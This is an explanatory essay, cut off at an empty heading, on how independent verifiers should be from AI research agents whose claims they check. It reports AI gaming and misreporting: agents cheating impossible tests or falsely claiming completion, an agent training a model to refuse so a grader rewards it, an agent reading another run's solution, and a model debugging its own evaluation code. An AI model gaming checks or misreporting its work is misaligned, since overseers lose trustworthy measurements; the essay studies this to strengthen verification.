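# Independence between verifiers and the AI systems whose research they check

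## Research claims, their checks and six senses of independence

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it write and run code, search the web and train other models. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

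Some systems now cover all the stages of research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which creates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and performs its own peer review. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) splits the work into eight steps, from drafting the task to writing the report, and has coding agents check themselves as they work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger project, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks, under rules meant to keep the human operators out of the coding and editing. OpenAI estimates from its own evaluation that by October 2026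 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight (TechRadar, *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié des…*, in French).

When an AI system does research, somebody has to decide whether to believe the results. Here, the producer is the AI system (or team of systems) whose result is being checked, and the verifier is whatever checks it, which may be a person, an organisation, another model or a program. A verifier's approval is worth more if the verifier is competent, and usually more still if it is independent of the producer. But "independent" can mean several things, and a verifier can easily be independent in one sense and dependent in another.

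### One claim, from question to report

In an invented example, an agent reports that its new training method halves a small language model's rate of deceptive answers on 1,000 questions, from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. An answer counts as deceptive if the model, under pressure from a user, asserts the opposite of what it says when asked the same question neutrally. The task is realistic, because in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents trained small models against deception and nine other faults.

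Someone chose the question before any code existed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) distinguishes setting a research area from choosing a specific question, and both from choosing which results to show. Fujimura notes that in earlier demonstrations people set the area and picked which outputs to show. In Fujimura's system, a person writes one or two sentences about the area, the agent does the rest, and the paper includes every evaluation run. Even those sentences seem to matter a good deal. When Fujimura dropped computer science as the required field and suggested societal problems, 14 of the agent's next 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems, though other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled test. In the deception example, whoever framed the question also supplied the specification, the statement of what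 a result must achieve, by defining "deceptive" and setting the goal that the rate should fall.

The agent next chooses its experiments: which model to train, which baseline to compare the result against, how many times to repeat the run, and which 1,000 questions to use. It can try thirty methods and report only one. The training code then carries out the method. A bug in this code may only make the method worse, but if some of the test questions end up in the training data, the final score will be too high.

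The measuring code is a separate program that puts the questions to the model before and after training, grades each answer and computes the rate of deception. Its author has to make small decisions about grading. For example, the specification doesn't cover refusals, and the easy choice is to count them as honest answers. Suppose the new method really just teaches the model to refuse half of all questions, whatever they are about. Before training, the model gave 400 deceptive answers out of 1,000. Afterwards, it answers only 500 questions and deceives in 200 of them. The grader counts the 500 refusals as honest and reports a rate of 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. Among the questions the model still answers, the rate is 40 per cent, the same as before training.

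Programmers guard against such slips with tests, short programs that run the measuring code on cases with known answers and check that it grades them correctly. If the agent wrote both the grader and the tests, it may well have written a test that counts a refusal as honest, and that test will pass. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues more generally that tests from the process that wrote the code inherit its assumptions, so they confirm that a program does what its author expected. Finally, the agent writes the report and decides whether to mention refusals at all.

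Who did the work may differ across these stages. A person might have written the definition of deception and a university might have published the questions, while the agent wrote the grader, the tests and the abstract. Descriptions such as "the AI did the research" or "humans supervised the research" are too coarse for a reader to work out what happened to the refusals.

### What an outcome check leaves to trust

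An outcome check settles a claim by an observed result, such as a test score, rather than by someone's opinion of the work. The deception claim seems well suited to this kind of check, because a sceptic can run the evaluation and read the score, whatever they think of the method's elegance or the agent's sincerity. Some of the most convincing results in automated discovery rest on outcome checks. Ding and colleagues point to AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid candidates, and to proof assistants, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if each step follows. They conclude that discovery is trustworthy when a verifier decides what counts, rather than the model's own judgement.

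The producer's honesty does become irrelevant, but only because we rely on someone else's work instead. Anyone who believes the figure of 20 per cent is trusting whoever wrote the grader. Ghanem observes that even a formal proof holds only relative to its specification and to assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. Laboratory experiments have a similar dependence. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that Ding and colleagues discuss, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later challenged the step at which it identified what it had made.

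When the AI system that produced a research claim also wrote the check on it, trusting the check means trusting the system. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests to judge those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. The researchers kept a separate evaluation hidden. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, six of the seven models ended with a program that scored −21.0 on the hidden evaluation, compared with −20.7 for random play. The models' own tests gave those six programs between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1. These figures are not a failure rate for research in general, because game-playing by trial and error is a harsh setting in which the agent has to discover what good play is as it goes along. They do show that work can fail completely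 and still get a near-perfect score on a test written by the system that produced it.

An outside test does not automatically solve this problem. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that revise themselves and argue that the separation has to cover the test data, the grading rules and access to the outcomes. The deception example shows why all three matter. Keeping the questions secret does not correct a grader that classifies refusals as honest. And if the agent sees its score after each attempt and tries again, it learns from the score even if it never sees a question. Pu and colleagues therefore want separately protected evidence for the final report. This is usually held-out data, test material that the producer never sees and that is used only to score its finished work.

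A score also can't settle every research claim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. "The rate on these 1,000 questions fell by half" is fairly crisp once somebody has decided how to count refusals. A claim such as "The model is now more honest" is fuzzy, and will remain so even with a better grader.

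### Six senses of independence

A verifier can be independent of a producer in at least six senses.

- Independence of authorship: the producer did not write the tests, the formal statements or the measuring code. In the example, somebody other than the agent wrote the grader.
- Independence of errors: the verifier is no likelier to miss the producer's mistakes than anyone else's. A reviewer who would also have counted refusals as honest lacks it.
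- Independence of access: the producer can neither alter the measurement nor learn what it contains. The agent cannot read the test questions or edit the file of results.
- Independence of choice: someone other than the producer decides which experiments count and which results the report includes. If the agent tried thirty methods, it does not get to pick the one that readers hear about.
- Independence of material: the verifier obtains for itself the model, data or logs that it examines. It takes the trained model from the machine where training finished, and does not settle for transcripts that the agent selected.
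- Independence of interest: the verifier neither gains nor loses by the verdict, and the party under judgement neither chooses nor pays it.

In practice, a verifier can be independent in some of these senses but not others. Suppose an outside firm with no stake in the method audits the deception claim. It writes its own grader, but with help from the language model the agent runs on. The firm has independence of interest and, in the ordinary sense, of authorship, yet its grader may well treat refusals just as the agent's did. Ghanem raises this objection to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for software verification that calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. Two organisations can meet all three conditions, license the same model and share its blind spots. In the experiment Maier describes, about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so a reviewer from a different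 laboratory would often have come from the same model family as the author.

In the opposite arrangement, a rival company's model runs the agent's own test file. Fujimura's system did this, with a research agent that ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, and a reviewer that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The reviewer re-ran each study using a verification program, kept in the research agent's own records, that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures. Such a re-run catches invented or miscopied numbers, but it would not catch the refusal mistake, because the agent's grader would print 20 per cent again. Fujimura's reviewer also compared claims with evidence and found problems of interpretation in the drafts, which the research agent then fixed. Using a different model helped with this second check, where any independence between the two models' errors could make a difference.

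A third verifier might use a different model to write a new grader, then leave it in a folder that the agent can open. The grader would be independent of the agent in authorship and probably in its errors, but not in access. Such access is easy to overlook. In one experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a version-control database that the two runs shared, which the experiment was not supposed to allow.

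Independence of material can fail even when developers share their code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83 per cent came with published code, but only 38 per cent with the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider reproduce a run. A verifier who has only the code can read how the agent would have measured deception, but must rely on the agent's own account of what happened.

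A verifier's independence, in any of the six senses, can depend on which agent it checks and how it does the check. Ghanem treats independence of errors as a property of the verifier and producer together, which one can estimate by comparing how often the verifier misses the producer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. A person who reads an agent's conclusion before forming a view has lost some independence from that agent.

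### Shared error and gaming

The refusal mistake in the example could happen without anyone intending to mislead. If neither the agent nor a verifier with similar habits considers refusals, the wrong number passes the check. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, build their case on this possibility. They set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that automated safety research could still produce convincing but badly wrong assessments, partly because agents may make mistakes that human reviewers do not expect. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. They illustrate the argument with examples but leave open how often such errors would survive review.

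The same number can also come from gaming (also called reward hacking), which means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. An agent that has read the grader can see that it does not penalize refusals and train the model to refuse. Current models cheat under some conditions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Such tasks cannot be passed honestly, so I would not expect rates this high in ordinary research.

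Honest shared errors and gaming need different remedies. Secrecy does not correct an error that the grader shares with the agent, such as counting refusals as honest. A verifier that makes different mistakes helps more, perhaps another kind of model or a person who asks what happened to the questions that the model declined. Against gaming, restricted access and held-out data do more than a different kind of verifier, which is little use if the agent can edit the file containing the results it reads. Even a verifier built on the agent's own model can expose an agent that trained on the test questions, provided the verifier has fresh questions that the agent never saw.

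Some cases fall between the two. An agent might try thirty methods in good faith and keep the one with the lowest measured rate of deception. If one of them teaches the model to refuse, the flawed grader will favour it, and the agent will report it without having cheated at any step. Guo and colleagues say of their own agents that a rise in self-assigned scores alongside worsening real performance "does not require explicit cheating". Counting refusals before and after training would expose the problem. Testing the model on new questions would not, because it refuses those too, and nor would locking the grader, because the agent never touched it.

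## Tests and measuring code written by the model under test

A verifier loses independence of authorship if the producer wrote any part of the evidence for the verdict, even a single test. Editing and debugging are treated as writing, because a one-line fix can change what a program counts. Reading is not, so if an agent learns how to beat somebody else's test by reading it, that is a failure of access.

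With language models, it is not always clear who the author is. A new session with the producer's own model, given only the task and asked for tests, counts here as a separate author because it has never seen the producer's work. It has the same training and may still make the producer's mistakes, but that concerns independence of errors. If the session starts by reading the producer's code, it is less separate.

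### Why a pass may show only agreement

Software engineers have long advised programmers against testing their own programs. The argument goes like this:

- A test encodes an understanding of the task, because somebody has to pick the inputs and decide what the right output is.
- When one author writes both the work and the test, one understanding goes into both.
- So if the author has misunderstood the task, the work and the test are wrong in the same way, and the work passes. A pass shows that the two agree, which falls short of showing that either is correct.

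In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe an agent that reads a specification, S, and arrives at an interpretation, Ŝ. From Ŝ it writes a program, P, and a test suite, T, and it revises until P passes T. If Ŝ differs from S, P can pass T even though neither matches S.

In a version of the deception example with 200 questions, the trained model returns empty answers instead of refusals. Before training, 40 of the 200 answers are deceptive. After training, 100 answers are empty and 20 of the other 100 are deceptive. The agent's counter divides the number of deceptive answers by 200 both times, so the measured rate falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. A counter that excluded empty answers would divide 20 by 100 and give 20 per cent, the same as before training.

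The agent also writes tests for its counter. One test might contain ten answers, three of them deceptive, with an expected result of 30 per cent. Both counters pass, since none of the answers is empty. Another test might contain five empty answers, four honest ones and one deceptive one. If the agent treats empty answers as not deceptive, it will set the expected result at 10 per cent, so its own counter will pass and the better counter will fail. The test would expose the problem only if the expected result were 20 per cent, but an agent that had thought of that would have written its counter to exclude empty answers.

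The share of all 200 questions that drew a deceptive answer did halve, so the 10 per cent figure isn't exactly false. But the agent is wrong to present it in its report as evidence that the model has become more honest.

### Whether the premises hold

A test's expected output shows its writer's understanding most clearly. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, distinguish a test that merely reaches faulty behaviour from one that also specifies the correct output. In their experiments, the tests that detected the most faults often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than other tests. The researchers suspect that these tests had better expected outputs, though they did not measure this directly. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports this explanation. Even when models had an explicit specification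 and inputs that were sure to trigger the faults, their corrected test suites detected at most about 30 per cent of the faults.

Some tests require less knowledge from their author. When nobody knows the exact right output, Sion and April recommend checking whether outputs relate to one another as they should. In the deception example, one could take the answers from before training, blank out half of them at random and count again. The model hasn't changed, so the rate should stay at about 20 per cent, but the agent's counter would report about 10 per cent and fail the check. The author can write this check without knowing the true rate, but choosing it still depends on understanding the problem well enough to think of blanking out answers.

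The assumption that an author brings the same understanding to writing code and testing it is only roughly true of language models, partly because they test less than they understand. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents written specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked them to write a complete test suite for each. It scored the suites by the share of mutants they caught, where a mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault. The best agent's suites caught 55 per cent, and four of the six agents stayed below 40 per cent. Most of the tests were valid, since the reference programs passed 88 per cent of them on average. When the same agents built the applications from the same specifications, their programs passed up to 93 per cent of the reference tests. The agents seem to have understood the specifications fairly well but left much of what they understood untested.

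Sion and April found the same thing in a smaller, preregistered study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services five times each, writing tests for every build. The researchers then counted how many of 46 seeded faults, each a local edit to a correct version of a service, the tests would catch. The builder's own tests caught 85.1 per cent. A new session with the same model wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code, then added more, and its tests caught 95.4 per cent. Most faults were easy to catch. The new session did better on 11 of the 46, worse on one, and tied on the other 34.

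The builder's programs, however, passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so the builder had no misunderstanding to carry over into its tests. The programs were correct, but the builder's tests were incomplete. For example, one requirement concerned the keys that stop a repeated payment request from going through twice. The builder correctly tied each key to the user but never tested this, so a seeded fault that tied the keys to the login session instead passed all the builder's tests. Sion and April call this weakness incomplete self-evidence. It differs from the one in the classic argument, and it matters most when somebody changes the program later. They also point out that a strong model and precise specifications may have suppressed the other failures.

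A model's understanding also depends on what it has just read, and Konstantinou and colleagues set out to measure this effect. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of programming problems, and kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. For each task they chose the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests, and dropped any that failed more than half. Each model then wrote tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a new session that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct reference.

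Tests from the same conversation detected about 14 per cent of the faults, and tests from the new session about 25 per cent. The new session did better for all five models, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. Both rates are low partly because the researchers picked faults that are hard to find, so they are a poor measure of how often model-written tests fail in general. The gap between them is more informative. Giving a model the task description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone, which suggests that the model was mostly testing what the code did. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not close the gap. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone but still found fewer faults.

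So the misunderstanding seems to come partly from the conversation and not only from the model. Starting a new session is an easy improvement, but the new session still missed three-quarters of these faults.

A mistake shared by the code and its tests can pass. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compares the tests that models write from buggy code with those they write from the corrected version. When the models saw buggy code, 3.84 per cent of their tests confirmed the bug, 2.98 per cent exposed it, and the remaining 93 per cent or so did neither. A developer who read only the results of such a suite would find slightly more evidence that the buggy behaviour was correct than that it was wrong.

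Silence therefore looks like the more common failure, at least in ordinary programming. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) collects real examples. In one, a model wrote a function to split a sum of money into equal shares, and the function returned an empty list for zero shares instead of reporting an error. In another, a function to shorten text returned some of the text even when the maximum length was zero. The instructions hadn't mentioned these cases, and both the models that wrote the code and the models that wrote tests without guidance missed them. The agent that overlooks empty answers is making the same sort of mistake.

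Passing self-written tests is still some evidence that the code is correct. The builder's tests in Sion and April's study caught most of the seeded faults, and a test can catch its author's slips. If the agent means to divide by 200 but types 20, its own test with three deceptive answers out of ten may reveal the error, but it can't reveal that 200 was the wrong number to use.

### When the agent's own tests decide that the work is finished

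In practice, an agent stops working when its own tests pass. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the consequences in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous ones. After every request, hidden tests written by the projects' developers checked the code, and the agents never learned the results.

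On average, the ten agents completed 51 per cent of the chains. They tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. In a separate measurement, the agents' own test suites rejected between 13 and 84 per cent of wrong implementations and passed the developers' correct implementation in only 30 to 56 per cent of cases. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. Asking an agent to review finished work did not help much, as the models judged correctly in 53 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

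*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that extend a single feature in several stages. When the last test an agent ran of its own in a stage passed, the hidden tests also passed only 52.7 per cent of the time. If the previous stage had gone wrong, this fell to 24.5 per cent. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

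An automated researcher works in much the same way. It writes a grader, builds a training run on the grader's scores, then analyzes the run. If the grader mishandles empty answers, every later step relies on the wrong number. The coding results probably don't transfer directly, since research code has no list of 20 requests, but they suggest that an agent is unlikely to go back and find the problem itself.

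A little outside information helps agents correct their mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta told the agents when verification had failed, without saying why, and allowed one repair after each failed request. Chain completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent. The agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

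A model can still be a competent tester of code it had no part in writing. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* that model-written tests detected faults in 69 per cent of cases when the model was given relevant retrieved context, compared with 17.2 per cent for general-purpose tests by human programmers. Their material included 29 historical bugs from real Python projects. The human tests were not aimed at those particular bugs, so the comparison somewhat favours the models.

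Tests written by an outside author can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that experienced engineers screened by hand, and agent developers used it for years to compare coding agents. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 problems in the set whose tests could let a wrong fix pass. Using an independent author removes one reason for a test to miss a mistake, but that author can still be careless or not know enough about the task.

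### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model had worked on the code that measured it. In a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic explains that because time was short, its staff used the model extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic describes this as part of a wider pattern in which evaluation depends more and more on the models themselves.

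Anthropic wrote that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. The company judged that this risk was not significant in this case, because it thought models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of that kind and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. It added that teams under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations.

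The answer is reasonable, but it covers only a model that wants to distort the results. A model with no such goal can still fix a crash in a grader by treating unreadable answers as failures, or as passes, and a tired engineer may accept the change. Anthropic's argument about goals does not make that less likely. Relying on the absence of evidence for bad goals is also somewhat circular if any of that evidence came through code the model had helped to repair. Anthropic does not identify in this passage which evaluations the model worked on, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

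Outsiders controlled some of the measurements reported in the card. The ARC Prize Foundation scored the model on private puzzle sets, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, independently ran a test of professional tasks. A bug that Claude introduced into Anthropic's infrastructure would not have affected those scores. Anthropic ran the other evaluations in-house, except where it mentions external testers.

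Commentators worried more about the trend than about this model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) complained that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. He also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but objected to Anthropic "marking their own homework". Both complaints mix the question of who wrote the measuring code with the question of who has a stake in the result.

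### Calibration and a second checker

If people don't have time to write every verifier, they can at least check the ones that models write. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that combines two ways of checking them. In its autonomous mode, a scout agent chooses an open problem and writes the program that will evaluate solutions to it, and no person approves that program.

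The scout must also supply at least four calibration cases, which are example solutions with known outcomes. For each valid case, the scout states the exact value the verifier should give. The verifier should reject the invalid cases or score them no higher than the starting solution. A fixed control program, which no agent can edit, runs the verifier on every case. Validation fails if a valid case gets the wrong value or an invalid one scores higher than the starting solution. Another agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier will accept, and the control program replays each attempt.

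In the deception example, a person could calibrate the counter on a file of 200 answers, 40 of them deceptive, and on a copy with half the answers blanked out. The measured deception rate should be about 20 per cent for both. The copy is useful because its expected result follows from how it was made, whatever anyone thinks about empty answers.

Calibration can also show how often a verifier errs. Ganesan's system searched telescope data for planets, and Ganesan tested the final version of its judging program on objects astronomers had already catalogued. The program accepted 47 of 60 known candidates from one list, 30 of 49 known planets from another, and none of 80 random fake claims. A rejection from this program is therefore rather weak evidence, and an acceptance is stronger evidence.

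Testing a verifier against known outcomes is a weaker check when the scout supplies those outcomes. Catalogued planets come from an outside source, but in the autonomous mode the scout writes both the verifier and its calibration cases. A scout that has misunderstood the problem may well choose cases that fit the misunderstanding, which is a reason to use the other remedy, a second checker written by a different author.

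After the search, a new agent receives the problem statement and the best solution, but never sees the verifier. It writes its own checker, tests it on cases it makes up, and uses it to evaluate the solution. The control program compares the result with the verifier's. If they differ, at least one of the two checkers is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

The first autonomous run searched for the largest set of 16-bit words that a reader could still tell apart after each had lost two bits. It found a set of 223 words, which tied the public record. The set passed the new agent's checker. The agent also added its own check, which found that the longest subsequence shared by any pair was 13 bits. Two words can be confused if they share a subsequence of 14 bits. The step cost 19 cents in model usage.

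In another run, all of these checks missed a mistake. The task was to sort 31 inputs with a fixed list of comparisons, using as few as possible, and the record was 180. The scout had to give a range for the score and wrote "186 to 175", meaning 175 was the best, but the control program treated the first number as the best. So a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364.

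The calibration step checked that the verifier computed the right values, but nobody checked whether better solutions scored higher. The auditing agent read the range as the scout had meant it. The second checker could not have helped, because it examined only the highest-scoring solution and would never have seen a record-breaking one. No agent found 179, and the mistake did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on an earlier task, so it isn't unique to models. He suggests adding a calibration check that better cases get better scores.

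A second checker can also reject correct work. Sion and April's independent tests initially blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the blocks came from the researchers' test-running software, which called certain tests without the inputs they needed, so every program failed them. The builder revealed this when it refused to "fix" its program and explained why the tests were failing. The number of blocked programs fell to eight after the researchers ran those tests properly, and to two after they removed invalid tests. A team that automatically accepted the independent verifier's results would have wasted a lot of work, so disagreements should go to someone who can investigate them.

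### How well generated verifiers agree with official ones

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested generated verifiers on a larger scale. The paper's harness, also called Veritas, is software that directs a language model to write verifiers and supplies its tools. It receives a task and the starting files, but no reference solution or attempt at the task, so it can't pick up mistakes by reading an attempt, which was the problem in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments.

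The researchers compared its verdicts with those of the official verifiers for four benchmarks. They first checked the official verifiers and dropped tasks on which these did not behave reliably. As a measure they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.

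| Benchmark | Kind of task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to real software | 0.720 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.548 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.465 |

If passes and failures were equally common, a kappa of 0.787 would mean agreement on about 89 per cent of attempts, and 0.465 would mean about 73 per cent. TB-Science is probably the benchmark closest to research, and its figure is in the lower half.

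Most of the errors were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. In one task, verifiers from two other harnesses relied on a guessed exact answer and rejected the correct solution because it didn't match. Official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong work. When the work is a research claim, an overly strict verifier makes someone recheck a good result, while a lenient one lets a false result into the next paper. But readers will soon ignore a verifier that rejects half of all good work.

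How the researchers directed the model mattered as much as which model they used. Seven ordinary harnesses running the same model, GLM-5.2, scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on τ²-bench. Veritas includes a short list of writing rules, such as to judge outcomes and not how they were reached. When the researchers removed this list, Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250. The remaining instructions led the model to add more checks, which rejected correct work.

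These figures probably overstate the verifiers' performance a little. Most of the attempts were artificial, such as the correct solution, an empty attempt or a correct solution with one line missing, and real agents' attempts may be harder to judge. The researchers had also developed Veritas on some of the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table. On the other hand, where an official verifier was too lenient, the scoring penalized a generated verifier that was rightly stricter.

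### Formal proof

Mathematics looks like the exception, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or whether the author understood it.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. A mathematical statement in Lean is a type, which is roughly a description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel assumes it has a proof of A, applies a short list of fixed rules to the function, and checks that the result is a proof of B. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it computes both sides and confirms that they are the same.

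The model may find its proof by any method, including trial and error or luck, and may use large, complicated programs to fill in the details. None of these has to be trustworthy, because Lean's kernel checks the complete proof object from the beginning. Lean's developers wrote the kernel without reference to any particular theorem, so its authorship is about as independent of the model as it can be. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but a sceptic can run the same proof through a separately written checker. A proof could also assume its conclusion as an extra axiom, so a careful reader asks Lean to list the axioms the proof uses.

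But the kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, which somebody had to write. Suppose a model is trying to prove that a training method at least halves the rate of deception. It has learned from the earlier example and defines the rate as deceptive answers divided by real answers. In Lean's ordinary arithmetic, dividing by zero gives zero. If the method makes the model leave every answer empty, the rate afterwards is 0 divided by 0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and 0 is less than half of the original 20 per cent. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't show that the method made the model more honest.

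It is just as easy to write a formal statement whose assumptions contradict one another, so that any conclusion follows from them, or one that leaves out a difficult case the English version covers. When a model writes both the formal statement and the English abstract, the same misunderstanding can again affect both, because the abstract describes what the model thinks it has proved.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician has to follow the whole argument to check one of those results. With a Lean proof, they only need to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and compare them with the manuscript's claim. This is usually much less work, but it still requires knowledge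 of the field. Counting the manuscripts with Lean proofs doesn't show how many of the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims.

The remedies for measuring code also apply to formal statements. A mathematician can calibrate a definition by proving that it gives the expected answer in familiar cases, and would notice if it gave a model with no answers a deception rate of zero. A second author can also write a formal statement from the English claim without seeing the first one, then try to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, and the kernel can check that proof too. If the proof fails, the two authors may have understood the claim differently.

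It probably matters that the verifier works from the English specification. In Sion and April's study, verifiers that read the specification before any code raised at least one open question in 91.1 per cent of runs. For one service, the researchers deliberately left five points vague, and these verifiers noticed two of them in several runs. Neither the builder nor a verifier that saw the code from the start ever raised those two points.

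Sometimes a suitable statement already exists. One of Ganesan's problems, from quantum information, was to find how much noise a certain kind of channel can take before it can no longer carry quantum information. Earlier researchers had proved that it can carry some at a noise level of 0.064956 and had published an exact program to certify such results. The Infinity Machine found a candidate that seemed to work up to about 0.0649671. Ganesan ran the earlier researchers' certifier on it, unchanged, and confirmed the result at 0.064966. The improvement is tiny, but neither Ganesan nor his agents decided what would count as an improvement.

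## Whether the producer and the verifier make the same mistakes

A person who had nothing to do with the agent can write a new grader for the deception claim and still repeat the agent's mistake of counting refusals as honest answers. The check then has independence of authorship but not independence of errors, so the reported rate is as wrong as before. Independence of errors depends on both the verifier and the agent. A reviewer who never thinks about refusals is a poor check on an agent that also overlooks them, but may be an excellent check on an agent whose weakness is arithmetic.

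### How shared difficulty lets flaws through

Ghanem uses a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail together. Let x be one case, such as one research claim among the many that an agent makes. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent's work on x contains a flaw, and t(x) the chance that the verifier misses that flaw if it is there. Suppose the two work apart, so that on any given case the verifier's luck does not depend on the agent's. A flaw then escapes on case x with probability b(x) × t(x), and the escape rate is the average of this product over all cases:

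escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E means the average over cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the second step only rearranges this definition. The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to be weak on the same cases as the agent.

Multiplying the two average error rates leaves out their covariance. Suppose b and t are both 0.05 on 90 per cent of cases and both 0.55 on the other 10 per cent, the hard cases. Each averages 10 per cent, so multiplying the averages predicts an undetected flaw in 1 per cent of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of the undetected flaws are in the hard cases.

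The coincident-failure ratio is the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected if the agent's and the verifier's errors were independent. Here, the verifier misses 10 per cent of flaws spread evenly over the cases, but 32.5 per cent of the agent's own flaws, because those cluster where the verifier is weak. The ratio is therefore 3.25.

No one in this example copied from anyone else, but some cases are hard for everyone, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this is enough to make the covariance positive. Ghanem argues that a shared model makes the problem worse, because a model that tends to write a faulty pattern also tends to overlook it. If the verifier reads the agent's reasoning first, the two no longer work separately, and the escape rate can be higher than the formula gives.

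The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, if one is strong where the other is weak. If a verifier misses 11 per cent of flaws on the easy cases and only 1 per cent on the hard ones, its average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the escape rate falls to 0.55 per cent, about half of what independence would give. A team that knows where its agent tends to go wrong can aim for this by building a verifier specifically for those cases.

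### When competence matters more

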